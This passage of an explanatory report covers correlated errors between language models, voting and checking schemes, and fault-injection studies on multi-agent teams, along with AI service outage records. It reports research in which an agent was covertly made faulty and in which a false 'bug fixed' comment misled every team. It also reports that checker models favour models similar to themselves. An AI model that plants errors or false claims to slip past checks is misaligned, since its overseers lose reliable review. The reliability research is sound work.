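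*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a separate study in which Nogueira and colleagues examined model-written code and found a similar result. Combining models made joint failures less common, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently. The improvement depended much more on which models the researchers combined than on the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

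### Two models that are each right 90% of the time

Accuracy alone says very little about joint errors. Suppose two drafting models each get 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. Their errors may fall on entirely different claims, or on exactly the same ones. Correlation expresses where a pair lies between these extremes. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For two models that are each 90% accurate,

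chance that both are wrong = 0.01 + 0.09 × correlation

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this correlation among 15 recent models from nine providers. The correlation between models from different providers averaged 0.38 on a hard multiple-choice test and 0.46 on a mixture of easier ones. The table uses the lower figure.

| Errors of the two models, per 1,000 claims | Both right | Exactly one wrong | Both wrong |
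|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same claim | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Independent | 810 | 180 | 10 |
| Correlation of 0.38, as in Chen | 844 | 112 | 44 |
| Always on the same claims | 900 | 0 | 100 |

In the third row, the second model is also wrong on 44 of the 100 claims the first model got wrong, although it is wrong on only 10% of all claims. An office that finds 100 bad letters and sends those claims to a second supplier's model should therefore expect many of them to come back wrong again.

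Choosing a different provider made little difference in these tests. Chen found average correlations of 0.40 and 0.53 among models from the same provider. For two models that are each 90% accurate, this implies that both would be wrong on about 46 and 58 of every 1,000 claims, compared with 44 and 51 for models from different providers.

### The same wrong answer

A joint error is easier to catch if the two wrong answers differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often they match. They took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. Their data came from two public leaderboards, which publish test results for many models:

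- On the Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Pairs gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time. Picking wrong options at random would give 12.7%.
- On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. Pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance.

They also had 20 models rate how well each of 60 CVs matched each of 30 job descriptions, and compared the scores with human ratings for a quarter of the 1,800 pairs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, their deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65.

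When models give the same wrong answers more often than chance, that doesn't prove they learned their mistakes from the same source. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would match more often than random guessing implies. A voter, however, accepts the shared wrong answer whatever the cause.

Kim and colleagues then examined which pairs of models most often made matching errors. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a maker added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of matching errors, and sharing an underlying architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a maker added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, with the rate rising by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

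Buyers who choose the two best models will therefore tend to get a pair with similar errors. The pair can still be a good purchase, because accurate models make fewer errors. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, employers did best when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models' ratings were more alike than those of models picked at random.

Models from different companies can also be closely related. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so each would have been nearly useless as a check on the other. The researchers knew of no public link between the two.

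Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of how confident the models are. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on questions with ten options. If they failed independently, both would be right on 81% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 0.1%, so they would agree on about 81.1%. If they actually agree on 90%, the score is 0.089 ÷ 0.189, or about 0.47. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

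Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. On two sets of test questions, the more accurate groups had higher similarity scores. Question difficulty explained little of this, and the study doesn't establish the cause. Like most of the work by Kim and colleagues, it covers multiple-choice questions and models that are now old.

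Similarity between models also weakens checking. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. If the claims office loses its checking agent and replaces it with a model similar to the one that drafts the letters, the replacement may approve more faulty letters.

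### Current models and other tasks

Studies from 2026 show the same problem in other kinds of work, although its size varies widely. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Six leading judges had an average correlation of 0.44 as a group, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges. The correlation between leading models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07. But the open-weight judges were less accurate, so adding them didn't always improve the majority's verdict.

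*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors of different models correlated at 0.59, which made 30 estimates worth about 1.65 independent ones. The study found no evidence that models from the same family made more similar errors than models from different families. Removing questions with suspect answer keys, which could create this pattern by making every model look wrong at once, changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

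*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures overstate how far the models share mistakes. If two forecasters both give an event a 50% chance, their errors will match whatever happens, even if 50% was the correct probability.

By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while correlations among eight other models averaged 0.90. The tasks and scoring differ from those in the forecasting study, so a low correlation on one kind of work does not guarantee a low correlation on another.

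Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). When every available model is wrong, no rule for choosing among their answers can produce the right one. The pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on only 2.3% of the problems. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a faulty answer key could account for some of the 17.

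A majority vote can be wrong even when one of the models is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If that rate applied to the third row of the joint-error table, the models would give the same wrong answer in about 38 of the 44 joint errors, and disagreement would alert a supervisor to only the other six.

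Tunctürk and colleagues compared three models in a study of chemical-hazard statements. On substances with several hazard statements, the best model never failed in 70 runs, while the other two failed 7 and 30 times. Voting corrected 36 of these 37 failures but did not clearly beat the best model. Voting can still protect an office from relying on the worst model if it doesn't know which of its models is best or may lose the best one. The test covered only nine substances, too few to establish how often the models' errors overlap.

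### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make a far stronger claim for consensus. Their system splits a job into small steps and gives each step to five agents. If the vote is close, it adds more agents, up to 13. They claim that agents each wrong on 5% of steps can together reach 3.4 errors per million, the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing.

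The calculation extends the formula for a vote of three. With five agents, the vote fails if at least three are wrong, which happens on about 0.116% of steps. With 13 agents, it fails if at least seven are wrong. The paper gives a failure rate of 3.4 per million steps for 13 agents, but its formula yields about one per million.

Both results depend on the agents' errors being independent, which Patel and colleagues justify by running the agents with different random seeds and settings. The researchers also assume that agents that go wrong will not tend to choose the same wrong answer. Different seeds do little to prevent mistakes that a model makes every time, and the results on Colombian law are a counterexample to the second assumption.

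The paper's own figures also undermine the claim. It reports a correlation of about 0.08 between errors of models from different families and gives a formula for correlated errors:

(1 − correlation) × independent failure rate + correlation × one agent's error rate

With a correlation of 0.08 and an error rate of 5%, this comes to about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. With Chen's correlation of 0.38, it comes to 19,000 per million. For 13 agents to stay within 3.4 errors per million, the correlation would have to be below about 0.00005. The paper states that 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, apparently because it has the formula for the limit the wrong way round.

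Patel and colleagues tried the system on financial documents, customer support and contracts, using GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. According to their appendix, the error rates follow directly from the voting formula, so they can't be used to test it. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that the system makes at most 3.4 errors per million steps would take about 880,000 consecutive steps without an error. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli made a related objection to N-version programming, arguing that experiments can't establish that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs.

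The system makes good use of disagreement. In one example, five agents split three to two over how serious a security report was, so a person reviewed it. But when all the agents make the same error, they vote unanimously, and the system brings in neither more agents nor a person. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that consensus can't correct such errors.

### When a second supplier helps

A second supplier is most useful when the first one stops answering or withdraws its model, provided the two don't depend on the same data centre. It also helps with faults specific to one company's service, such as the misrouted requests that lowered the quality of Anthropic's answers in 2025. The second model will also catch some of the first model's ordinary mistakes. In the joint-error table, it is right on 56 of the first model's 100 errors.

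A second model doesn't provide a backup when the file contains the wrong policy or an instruction is unclear. If the office's rules don't say whether a £100 excess applies before or after a payment limit, both models may settle on the same mistaken reading. A second model also doesn't help with policy wording that leads most models to the same wrong interpretation, or with claims that no model can handle. The office needs a different kind of check for these cases, such as a program that looks up the current policy or a supervisor who knows the rule.

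To find out how much protection a particular pair of models gives, the office can run both on old claims whose correct decisions it knows and count the errors they share. A hundred claims are too few, because at a correlation of 0.38 they would produce only about four shared errors, and chance could easily double or halve that number. A thousand would produce about 44, usually within 13 either way. Counting disagreements on live claims takes less work, but it misses every case in which both models make the same mistake.

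## Experiments on AI teams with a faulty or missing agent

Shared errors limit how much a vote can help, but in many AI teams the agents pass work to one another instead of voting. An agent that receives a bad file may correct it, ignore it or build on it. To find out what happens, researchers have corrupted, silenced or removed one agent in a working team and compared the results with those of the intact team.

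### One agent that makes mistakes

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six existing teams without telling the other agents. They used two methods. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that it keeps doing its job but adds mistakes that the others are unlikely to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts its messages before they arrive, which lets the researchers control the number of errors. By default, it altered every message and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones.

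Two of the teams were linear, with each agent handing its work to the next. Two were flat, with all the agents talking to one another. The other two were hierarchical, with one agent above the others. In one of these, two agents debated and a third judged them. The tasks were programming, arithmetic, translation and judging chatbot answers. On average, one faulty agent reduced performance by 5.5% in the hierarchical teams, 10.5% in the flat teams and 23.7% in the linear teams.

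The ranking was the same for both models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and for both ways of introducing errors. The exact figures are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2%. One linear team and one flat team did only programming, which may have widened the gap between the structures, because faulty agents caused an average drop of 22.6% in programming, compared with 4.7% in translation.

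Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' resilience to the agent at the top, which always receives several agents' attempts at the same job. The linear teams lacked this redundancy because the faulty agent was their only coder. A hierarchy with a single worker would lack it too.

The teams coped better with obvious errors, where the code broke the rules of the programming language, than with subtle ones, where the code looked correct but did the wrong thing. Three teams performed better with 60% of lines corrupted than with 40%, because the other agents then noticed the errors and asked for corrections. Sometimes a team did better with planted errors than without them, because an agent that went back to fix a planted error also fixed one of its own.

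However, a code comment claiming the bug had been fixed could mislead all six teams into accepting a faulty program. Reid and colleagues consider such trust typical of language models, which tend to accept flawed input that a human colleague might question.

Huang and colleagues tested two ways to make the agents less trusting. The Challenger gives every agent an added instruction to question the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects mistakes. They tried both on a linear team with an analyst, a coder and a tester. The team solved 76.2% of its programming problems when no agent was faulty, and 43.3% when AutoTransform had made the coder faulty. The Challenger raised the lower figure to 70.7%, the Inspector to 74.4%, and the two together to 75.0%.

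The combination therefore recovered 96.4% of the lost performance. The paper's abstract describes this figure as the share of errors recovered, which is a different quantity. When AutoInject corrupted the messages instead, the combination raised the score from 40.9% to 73.8%, recovering about 93% of the loss.

These results also show the effect of losing the Inspector. A team with both protections would fall from 75.0% to 70.7%, while one with only the Inspector would fall from 74.4% to 43.3%. In the claims office, telling the drafting agent to question the clauses it receives would similarly provide some cover if the checking agent were out of service.

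GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now several generations old, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often current agents would catch another agent's mistake. The ranking has also held up less well than the explanation for it.

### Messages that never arrive

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three teams more than 29,000 times with models from 2026, and delayed, damaged or deleted messages between agents. They found nearly the reverse order, with the flat team completing 53.0% of its tasks, the linear team 3.3% and the hierarchical team 3.2%.

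The teams had the same names as those in the earlier study but different designs. In the linear team, a planner instructed a worker, a verifier checked the worker's evidence, and a final agent made the decision. The flat team was the same except that the worker also sent its evidence directly to the final agent. The hierarchical team had a supervisor and only one worker, so the supervisor had no second version to compare.

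The flat team's lead depended on where the researchers placed the faults. Five of the six faults in the main test affected the message carrying the worker's evidence, for which the flat team had a second route. When the researchers deleted that message, the flat team's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than the other teams', but the difference was less than one percentage point when they deleted an earlier message.

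Both studies therefore suggest that a team's structure matters less than whether the information exists outside the faulty or missing agent. Switching to the flat structure turned 19% to 27% of the failed runs into successes, while switching to another model did so for at most 4.5%.

The timing of the loss also mattered. The table shows results for one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on website administration tasks that it had completed when no messages were lost.

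| Team | Request to the worker lost | Information returned to the team lost | Final evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

On these tasks the agents consult the website repeatedly, so a later look-up can replace a lost one. In 110 runs of the linear and hierarchical teams, the researchers deleted a result on its way back. Another table of data arrived later in 82 of these runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. All 28 runs in which no later table arrived failed. Once the look-ups had finished, these teams had no way to recover the missing evidence.

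In other tasks (programming, office work and questions about the Reddit forum), teams had no second chance, and none succeeded after losing the request or the returned information.

The experiment also measured how often a failure produced no immediate warning. This happened in 20.7% of the failures with complete records. The rate was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and zero when the final evidence didn't arrive at all. For the claims office, this means that a file with one policy clause missing is more dangerous than a missing file, because it is less likely to trigger a warning.

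The scoring was strict, which partly explains the low success rates. A run with the right answer still counted as a failure if the answer didn't rest on the expected evidence. That standard suits a claims letter, which has to cite the clause it relies on, but would be too strict for many other jobs.

A lost message also does less damage than a lost agent. The flat team coped because the worker had already found the evidence and a copy was being sent by another route. If the worker had crashed before finding it, there would have been no evidence to send by either route.

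### Networks of agents that sometimes answer at random

*ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied larger teams in which every agent works on the same question. Each agent first answers alone. In each of the next two rounds, it sees the previous answers of the agents linked to it and can revise its own. The team then chooses its answer by majority vote.

To imitate failures, the researchers made each agent give a random answer with probability p in each round. At p = 0 every agent works normally, and at p = 1 every answer is random. They measured accuracy at six values of p and drew a curve through the results. Their resilience score is the area under this curve divided by the accuracy at p = 0. Since p runs from 0 to 1, the area equals the average accuracy:

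resilience = average accuracy over all values of p ÷ accuracy at p = 0

Suppose a team's accuracy is 80% with no failures and falls to 78%, 70%, 50%, 25% and 10% as p rises in steps of 0.2. Its average accuracy, with the two end points given half the weight of the others, is 53.6%, and its resilience is 0.67.

A poor team might start at 20% accuracy and then score 20%, 19%, 17%, 14% and 10%. It averages only 17%, but its resilience is 0.85. A team that always guesses would score a perfect 1, because its accuracy would not fall. An example in the paper's appendix shows a milder form of the same problem, with a ten-agent team that has a respectable resilience of 0.812 but answers only 40.6% of questions correctly. Anyone choosing between teams should therefore look at the accuracy curve as well as the ratio.

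The researchers first built 30 random networks and tested them on naming legal chess moves. The networks stayed much more accurate than a single agent as the error rate rose, and networks with more agents and links were generally more resilient.

The researchers then trained a model to design networks for a given number of agents and links, and refined each agent's instructions to suit its position in the network. They compared this method, ResMAS, with four existing ones on mathematics, general knowledge and chess, using 10, 15 or 20 agents and three different numbers of links for each team size. ResMAS had the highest resilience in all 27 comparisons. Its lead over the best rival averaged about 0.03 and ranged from 0.002 to 0.091, though the smallest lead could easily be due to chance.

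Extra links helped these optimised teams less than the results from random networks suggested. In mathematics, tripling the links among ten agents changed resilience from 0.813 to 0.806, while doubling both agents and links raised it to 0.849. The extra agents cost money on every question, and the researchers designed their method partly to avoid simply adding more agents.

The score is also a poor measure of how well a team copes with losing one agent. In a team of ten, p = 0.2 means two random answers per round on average, and higher values mean more. A team could lose one agent without difficulty and still get a low score because it does badly when eight are failing.

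A random answer also differs from a missing one because it reaches the other agents, may mislead them and counts in the final vote. When an agent is absent, the others receive nothing from it, and the program can detect that an answer is missing. The ResMAS instructions to be wary of misleading answers from neighbours don't help an agent whose neighbour is silent.

Random answers may also be easier to outvote than the mistakes models make in practice. Two agents answering at random will seldom agree, whereas different models often choose the same wrong answer. A network that withstands random answers may therefore do worse when several agents misread a policy in the same way.

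### A vote that loses one of its three replicas

The University of Hull voting study includes a few cases in which a replica was actually missing. Tunctürk and colleagues worked with a system that looks up a chemical's official hazard statements, such as a warning that it is highly flammable. One agent finds the chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency website, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the statements from the images.

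The experiment tested only the agent that reads the pages, using saved copies so that every model received the same input. The nine substances included acetone, nicotine and paracetamol. Each of three models read each page ten times. An answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the same statements as the official record.

| Failures | Two substances with one statement | Seven substances with several statements |
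|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 |
| Majority vote | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 |

The voter tested each statement separately and kept it if most of the available models had listed it. This corrected 36 of the two weaker models' 37 failures.

Three of Gemini's calls ended in server errors even after retries, so three of the 90 votes had only two models, and both had to agree. One of these votes, on acetone, failed because Qwen left out a statement that GPT-5-mini had listed. None of the 87 votes with all three models failed. Three cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an outage can keep the vote from correcting one model's mistake.

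A different voting rule could have prevented it, such as passing the disagreement to a person or keeping every statement that either model listed. Keeping every statement would also let false warnings through, but for hazardous chemicals a false warning may be better than a missing one.

The 37 failures came from four of the seven substances. Qwen failed all ten times on each of three substances, and Gemini's seven failures were all on a fourth, for which it returned no statements. The vote's good record depended partly on luck, because if Gemini's failures had been on one of Qwen's three substances, both models would have missed the same statement and the vote would have failed seven more times. Even if the two models' failures are unrelated, the chance of no overlap is four in seven.

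Tunctürk and colleagues also calculated from the models' separate results that the vote would fail 3.6% to 6.2% of the time, assuming that 80% of future substances would have several statements. The range was 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini alone and 8.2% to 12.6% for Gemini alone. If the voting component itself failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats repeated readings of the same page as separate evidence. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the results no longer showed a clear difference between the vote and GPT-5-mini. The researchers also chose the nine substances for convenience, and some models may have relied on memorized public hazard records instead of reading the images.

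### Removing an agent altogether

Engineers who study networks of computers often start with crashes, in which a machine stops working. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares AI teams to these networks, but notes that language models can also fail in less clearly defined ways. For an AI team, the closest equivalent to crashing a machine is a leave-one-out test, which runs the team without one agent and records the change in its success rate.

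In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed agents from teams running GPT-5.4. The teams worked on four sets of tasks: crafting objects in a Minecraft-like game, office work, research in a fixed collection of documents, and programming. Each team had four or five specialists. In some versions, an extra agent, the orchestrator, assigned the work and wrote the final answer.

The programming team depended on its coder because no other agent could write or change the program. Without the coder, the planner, tester and reviewer still ran but had little or no chance of success. Teams with an orchestrator also had little or no chance of success without it, even though it had no tools to act on the task itself.

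Some of these orchestrated teams let the specialists talk directly to one another, but this didn't make up for the orchestrator's absence. Other versions were built without an orchestrator, and the same specialists shared their findings and stopped when enough of them agreed. The dependence on an orchestrator therefore comes partly from the program that runs the team. If the claims office wants its agents to work without a coordinator, someone has to write the rules for that before the coordinator fails.

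An orchestrator can sometimes cover for a missing specialist, though not necessarily well. *PublicAgent* (2025) tested a system that answers questions using public data, removing one of four specialists at a time and leaving the orchestrator to do the missing work. Across five models, reports produced without the data-analysis agent lost 76% to 100% of comparisons with the full team's reports, and those produced without the data-finding agent lost 79.5% to 98%. The judges chose which report they preferred, so these figures don't measure how many of the losing reports were wrong.

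Jiang (2025), in *MAS-KCL*, removed agents from a system that maps how pieces of knowledge depend on one another. Every removal made the results worse, and removing the critic, the agent that gave negative feedback, did the most damage.

Duplicated roles gave the opposite result in the office team studied by Lu and colleagues, which had two identical agents for customer records and email. The second agent added nothing to the full team's success, so a leave-one-out test would give each a score close to zero. A manager who read the two scores separately might conclude that the office needed neither agent and switch off both.

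The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this mistake by averaging an agent's effect over teams of every size. The average therefore includes the value that either of the two email agents has when the other is absent. The leave-one-out score is still the right measure for deciding whether to switch off a single agent while everything else works, but not for planning around an outage that may take out several agents at once.

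Removing an agent sometimes improved a team's results. Lu and colleagues used 100 office tasks to find the agent whose removal looked most beneficial, then tested the smaller team on 200 others. Its success rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the full team's, and it processed 26.5% less text. On document research, the same procedure lowered the success rate, starting with the first agent removed.

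A loss in performance can also go almost unnoticed if only one measure is tracked. When Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind the safety reviewer in a team of medical agents, accuracy on diagnostic questions fell by only one percentage point, but the score for ethical reasoning fell by eight.

Testing every possible removal is expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to estimate the effect. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (2025) reported that this worked well for debating teams built on GPT-3.5 and another older model. However, Lu and colleagues found that on the crafting tasks, the estimates disagreed with real removals in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. An operator who asks a model whether the office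 can manage without one of its agents may therefore get a falsely reassuring answer.

Lu and colleagues removed agents before the work began, so the remaining agents didn't inherit half-finished tasks or incomplete records. A real team might recover from losing an agent but not from losing the team's shared memory. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that can disrupt messages between agents and the agents' calls to models and tools. Support for injecting memory and coordination faults is still in development.

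Coordination faults may also be hard to see. *OrchestraBench* (2026) warns that a task sent to the wrong agent can still produce a plausible answer. A claims office could test its coordinator on dummy claims. It could stop the coordinator after it makes a payment but before the payment is recorded, then restart it and check whether it pays again.

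## Outage records of deployed AI services

Outages of hosted models are unplanned, unlike experiments in which researchers choose which agent to remove from a team and when. Suppliers' status pages, engineers' internal incident files and users' complaints differ on how often these outages happen, mainly because each counts something different.

### What suppliers reported up to 2024

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers the 542 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had announced on their status pages by the end of August 2024, across eight services. OpenAI's records began in February 2021 and the other two companies' in 2023.

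During an outage, engineers post updates on a status page when they start investigating, identify the fault, begin monitoring a fix and restore service. For a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, OpenAI marked the start of the investigation at 17:56 and the return of service at 20:56. Finding the fault took two hours and 43 minutes, and applying a fix took ten minutes. Users had begun to complain in unusual numbers at about 17:30, nearly half an hour before the official start.

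| Service | Median time to resolve an incident | Mean time to resolve | Days with no outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 1.23 hours | 2.56 hours | 92.7% |
| ChatGPT | 1.32 hours | 3.64 hours | 88.9% |
| Anthropic API | 0.77 hours | 2.81 hours | 94.0% |
| Claude | 0.93 hours | 3.16 hours | 93.1% |

An API is the connection that lets a customer's own programs use a model. The means are far above the medians because a few incidents lasted much longer than the rest. More than 90% ended within ten hours, but about 6% to 8% lasted over a day. In the claims office, a typical incident would delay about 50 claims, which the agents could clear later if they had spare capacity. An incident lasting a full working day would delay 400.

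Availability percentages can understate how severe outages were for the people affected. When Chu and colleagues calculated availability, they followed OpenAI's practice of counting each minute of a partial outage, which affects only some users, as 0.3 of a minute. All the outages of Anthropic's API were partial, so their 1,675 minutes counted as 502, which gives an availability of 99.92% instead of 99.72%. A customer affected by every outage lost about 28 hours, compared with about eight in the weighted total.

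Services from the same company often failed together. When one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the others had one on the same day more than 80% of the time, and 72% of the company's incidents affected all three. An office that planned to fall back from the Claude app to Anthropic's API would have had very little protection. At OpenAI, only 8% of incidents affected all four of its services.

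Chu and colleagues saw no link between outages at different companies and suggested using one company's service to back up another's, but their data support this only weakly. ChatGPT had an outage on seven of Claude's 29 outage days, compared with about three expected by chance given its overall record. The data on the two companies' APIs, which matter more to an office that runs agents, give better support for using one as a backup. OpenAI's API had an outage on one of the 25 days when Anthropic's did, compared with about two expected by chance. The numbers are too small to settle the question, and two outages on the same day may not overlap in time.

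The working week probably explains part of the overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic both had more incidents on weekdays, with a peak between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Two services that fail mostly at busy times will fail together more often than their average failure rates imply, even if they share no equipment. The arithmetic is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, where hard inputs play the role that busy hours play here.

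### Causes and repairs in Microsoft's files

Only 6% of the incident reports on the status pages included an explanation after the event, so most of what outsiders know about causes comes from researchers whom suppliers have allowed to study their internal files. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers.

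Infrastructure faults, such as worn-out chips or broken network links, caused 27.2% of the severe incidents analysed in detail. Wrong settings caused 24.5%, bugs in code 21.5%, customers' use of the service 14.1%, and operators' mistakes, such as relying on expired credentials, 12.7%.

In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service returned results without an error, but the answers were poor or a content filter malfunctioned. Faulty chips, for example, could make a model produce gibberish. This is a rare measurement of silent quality loss in real services, though gibberish is much easier to notice than a wrong policy limit.

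People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Repairs to the generative AI services took about 70% longer on average, but Microsoft did not allow the researchers to publish the actual hours. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview at the time, so these gaps may have narrowed since.

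*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs trained models for customers. About 60% of the incidents started in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and produces its answers, and request timeouts were the largest group of these. Infrastructure caused about 20%, faulty model settings 16%, and problems with alerts, routing or the release of new versions 4%. Monitors caught about 74% of the incidents before customers complained.

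Microsoft's incidents took much longer to bring under control than those on the public status pages. A quarter took more than about 32 hours in April and more than about 49 in May, while Chu and colleagues found that three-quarters of OpenAI's incidents were over within three hours. This doesn't show that Microsoft is slower, because Ranganathan and colleagues timed incidents from the start of the fault, not from the first announcement, and left out the less serious ones.

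Of the 156 incidents, 150 affected only one endpoint, the address at which a customer's program reaches a particular model. A second endpoint on the same platform would therefore usually have been working, so a backup may not require a second supplier. Engineers ended only seven of the incidents by sending traffic elsewhere, and 2.7% of those in Chen and colleagues' study. Neither figure measures how often rerouting would have worked, because the researchers recorded only what engineers did. In almost half of the 2025 incidents, engineers just monitored the fault, often because it cleared up by itself.

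A service can also continually fail to complete a small share of requests without having an incident. Ranganathan and colleagues report that 2.72% of one customer's requests timed out in February 2025, and 0.47% in March, after engineers changed how the system handled long-running requests. If the claims office made one request per claim, the February rate would mean about 11 failures a day.

### From six disruption days to 51

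User reports suggest a much steeper rise in disruptions. Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting website Downdetector, analysed 3.7 million reports by American users of AI and cloud services between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. It counted six "high-signal disruption days" across four AI apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2026). Claude had 39 of the 51. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* lists seven for Google's Gemini, three for Microsoft's Copilot and two for ChatGPT.

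A day counts if a service receives more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. A service with a median of 20 reports has a threshold of 200, and one with a median of 2,000 has a threshold of 20,000, so an outage that prompts 5,000 reports counts for the first but not the second. A ten-minute failure and a ten-hour failure each count as one day if they draw enough reports.

Growth also distorts the count. nocode.tech's *User reported AI disruptions surged* notes that Claude had almost no Downdetector reports in early 2025 and a steady flow from mid-July. If Ookla took the median over the whole period, those quiet months lowered the threshold for 2026. A service with a median of 20 reports that later gets 100 on an ordinary day would register a disruption at slightly more than 200. ChatGPT's size has the opposite effect. It had only two disruption days in early 2026, although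 OpenAI had two of the largest single-day totals in the data.

Although Claude's 39 days were 43% of the quarter, it was down for far less of that time. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites Anthropic's own figure of about 99.05% availability for its API over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. That is poor by the usual standards of business software and a marked decline from the 99.92% that Chu and colleagues calculated for the period to August 2024, which would be less than two hours of disruption in 90 days.

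Zahn's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* (2026) put total downtime in the 90 days to 4 September at 13 hours for Claude and eight for ChatGPT, a ratio of less than two to one. Ookla, covering a different period, counted 39 disruption days against two. Anyone choosing a supplier by Ookla's count would greatly overestimate the difference in downtime.

### How a supplier's maintenance reached ChatGPT

Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its coding tool Codex began to see errors at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time on 23 July 2026. OpenAI (2026) later traced the fault to an infrastructure provider that it did not name.

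During routine network maintenance, the provider's maintenance system extended the work to devices outside the plan, including some that carried traffic into and out of its regions (separate groups of data centres). This removed routes that directed the traffic. OpenAI's services then could not reliably reach the other systems they depended on, so their requests failed or timed out and users saw errors.

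OpenAI's engineers began to move traffic out of the affected region at about 8:49. The provider reversed the change and restored connections by about 11:26. Its automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a system with traffic, then switched on in more regions and discarded legitimate requests, causing a second wave of failures. Everything recovered at about 2:26 in the afternoon, after OpenAI and the provider lifted the protection and raised network limits.

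Customers learned little of this at the time. BTW Media recorded that OpenAI opened its incident notice 52 minutes after the errors began, at 8:36, and listed 18 of its own components as affected. At 9:48 the company mentioned a "downstream infrastructure provider". By 10:23 it had not named the provider or said where the fault was or what had caused it. An office with a second AI supplier in reserve could not tell whether that supplier depended on the same network.

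In another incident in late July, this one caused by a fault of OpenAI's own, recovery came in two stages. According to OpenAI, a settings update was incompatible with the version of an internal service already in use, and people could not log in. Engineers reversed the update and restored service, but a separate bug in the system that distributes such updates then caused a second round of errors. An office that moves its work to a substitute might do well to keep it there for a few hours after service first returns.

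### Claude, Grok and ChatGPT on 3 September 2026

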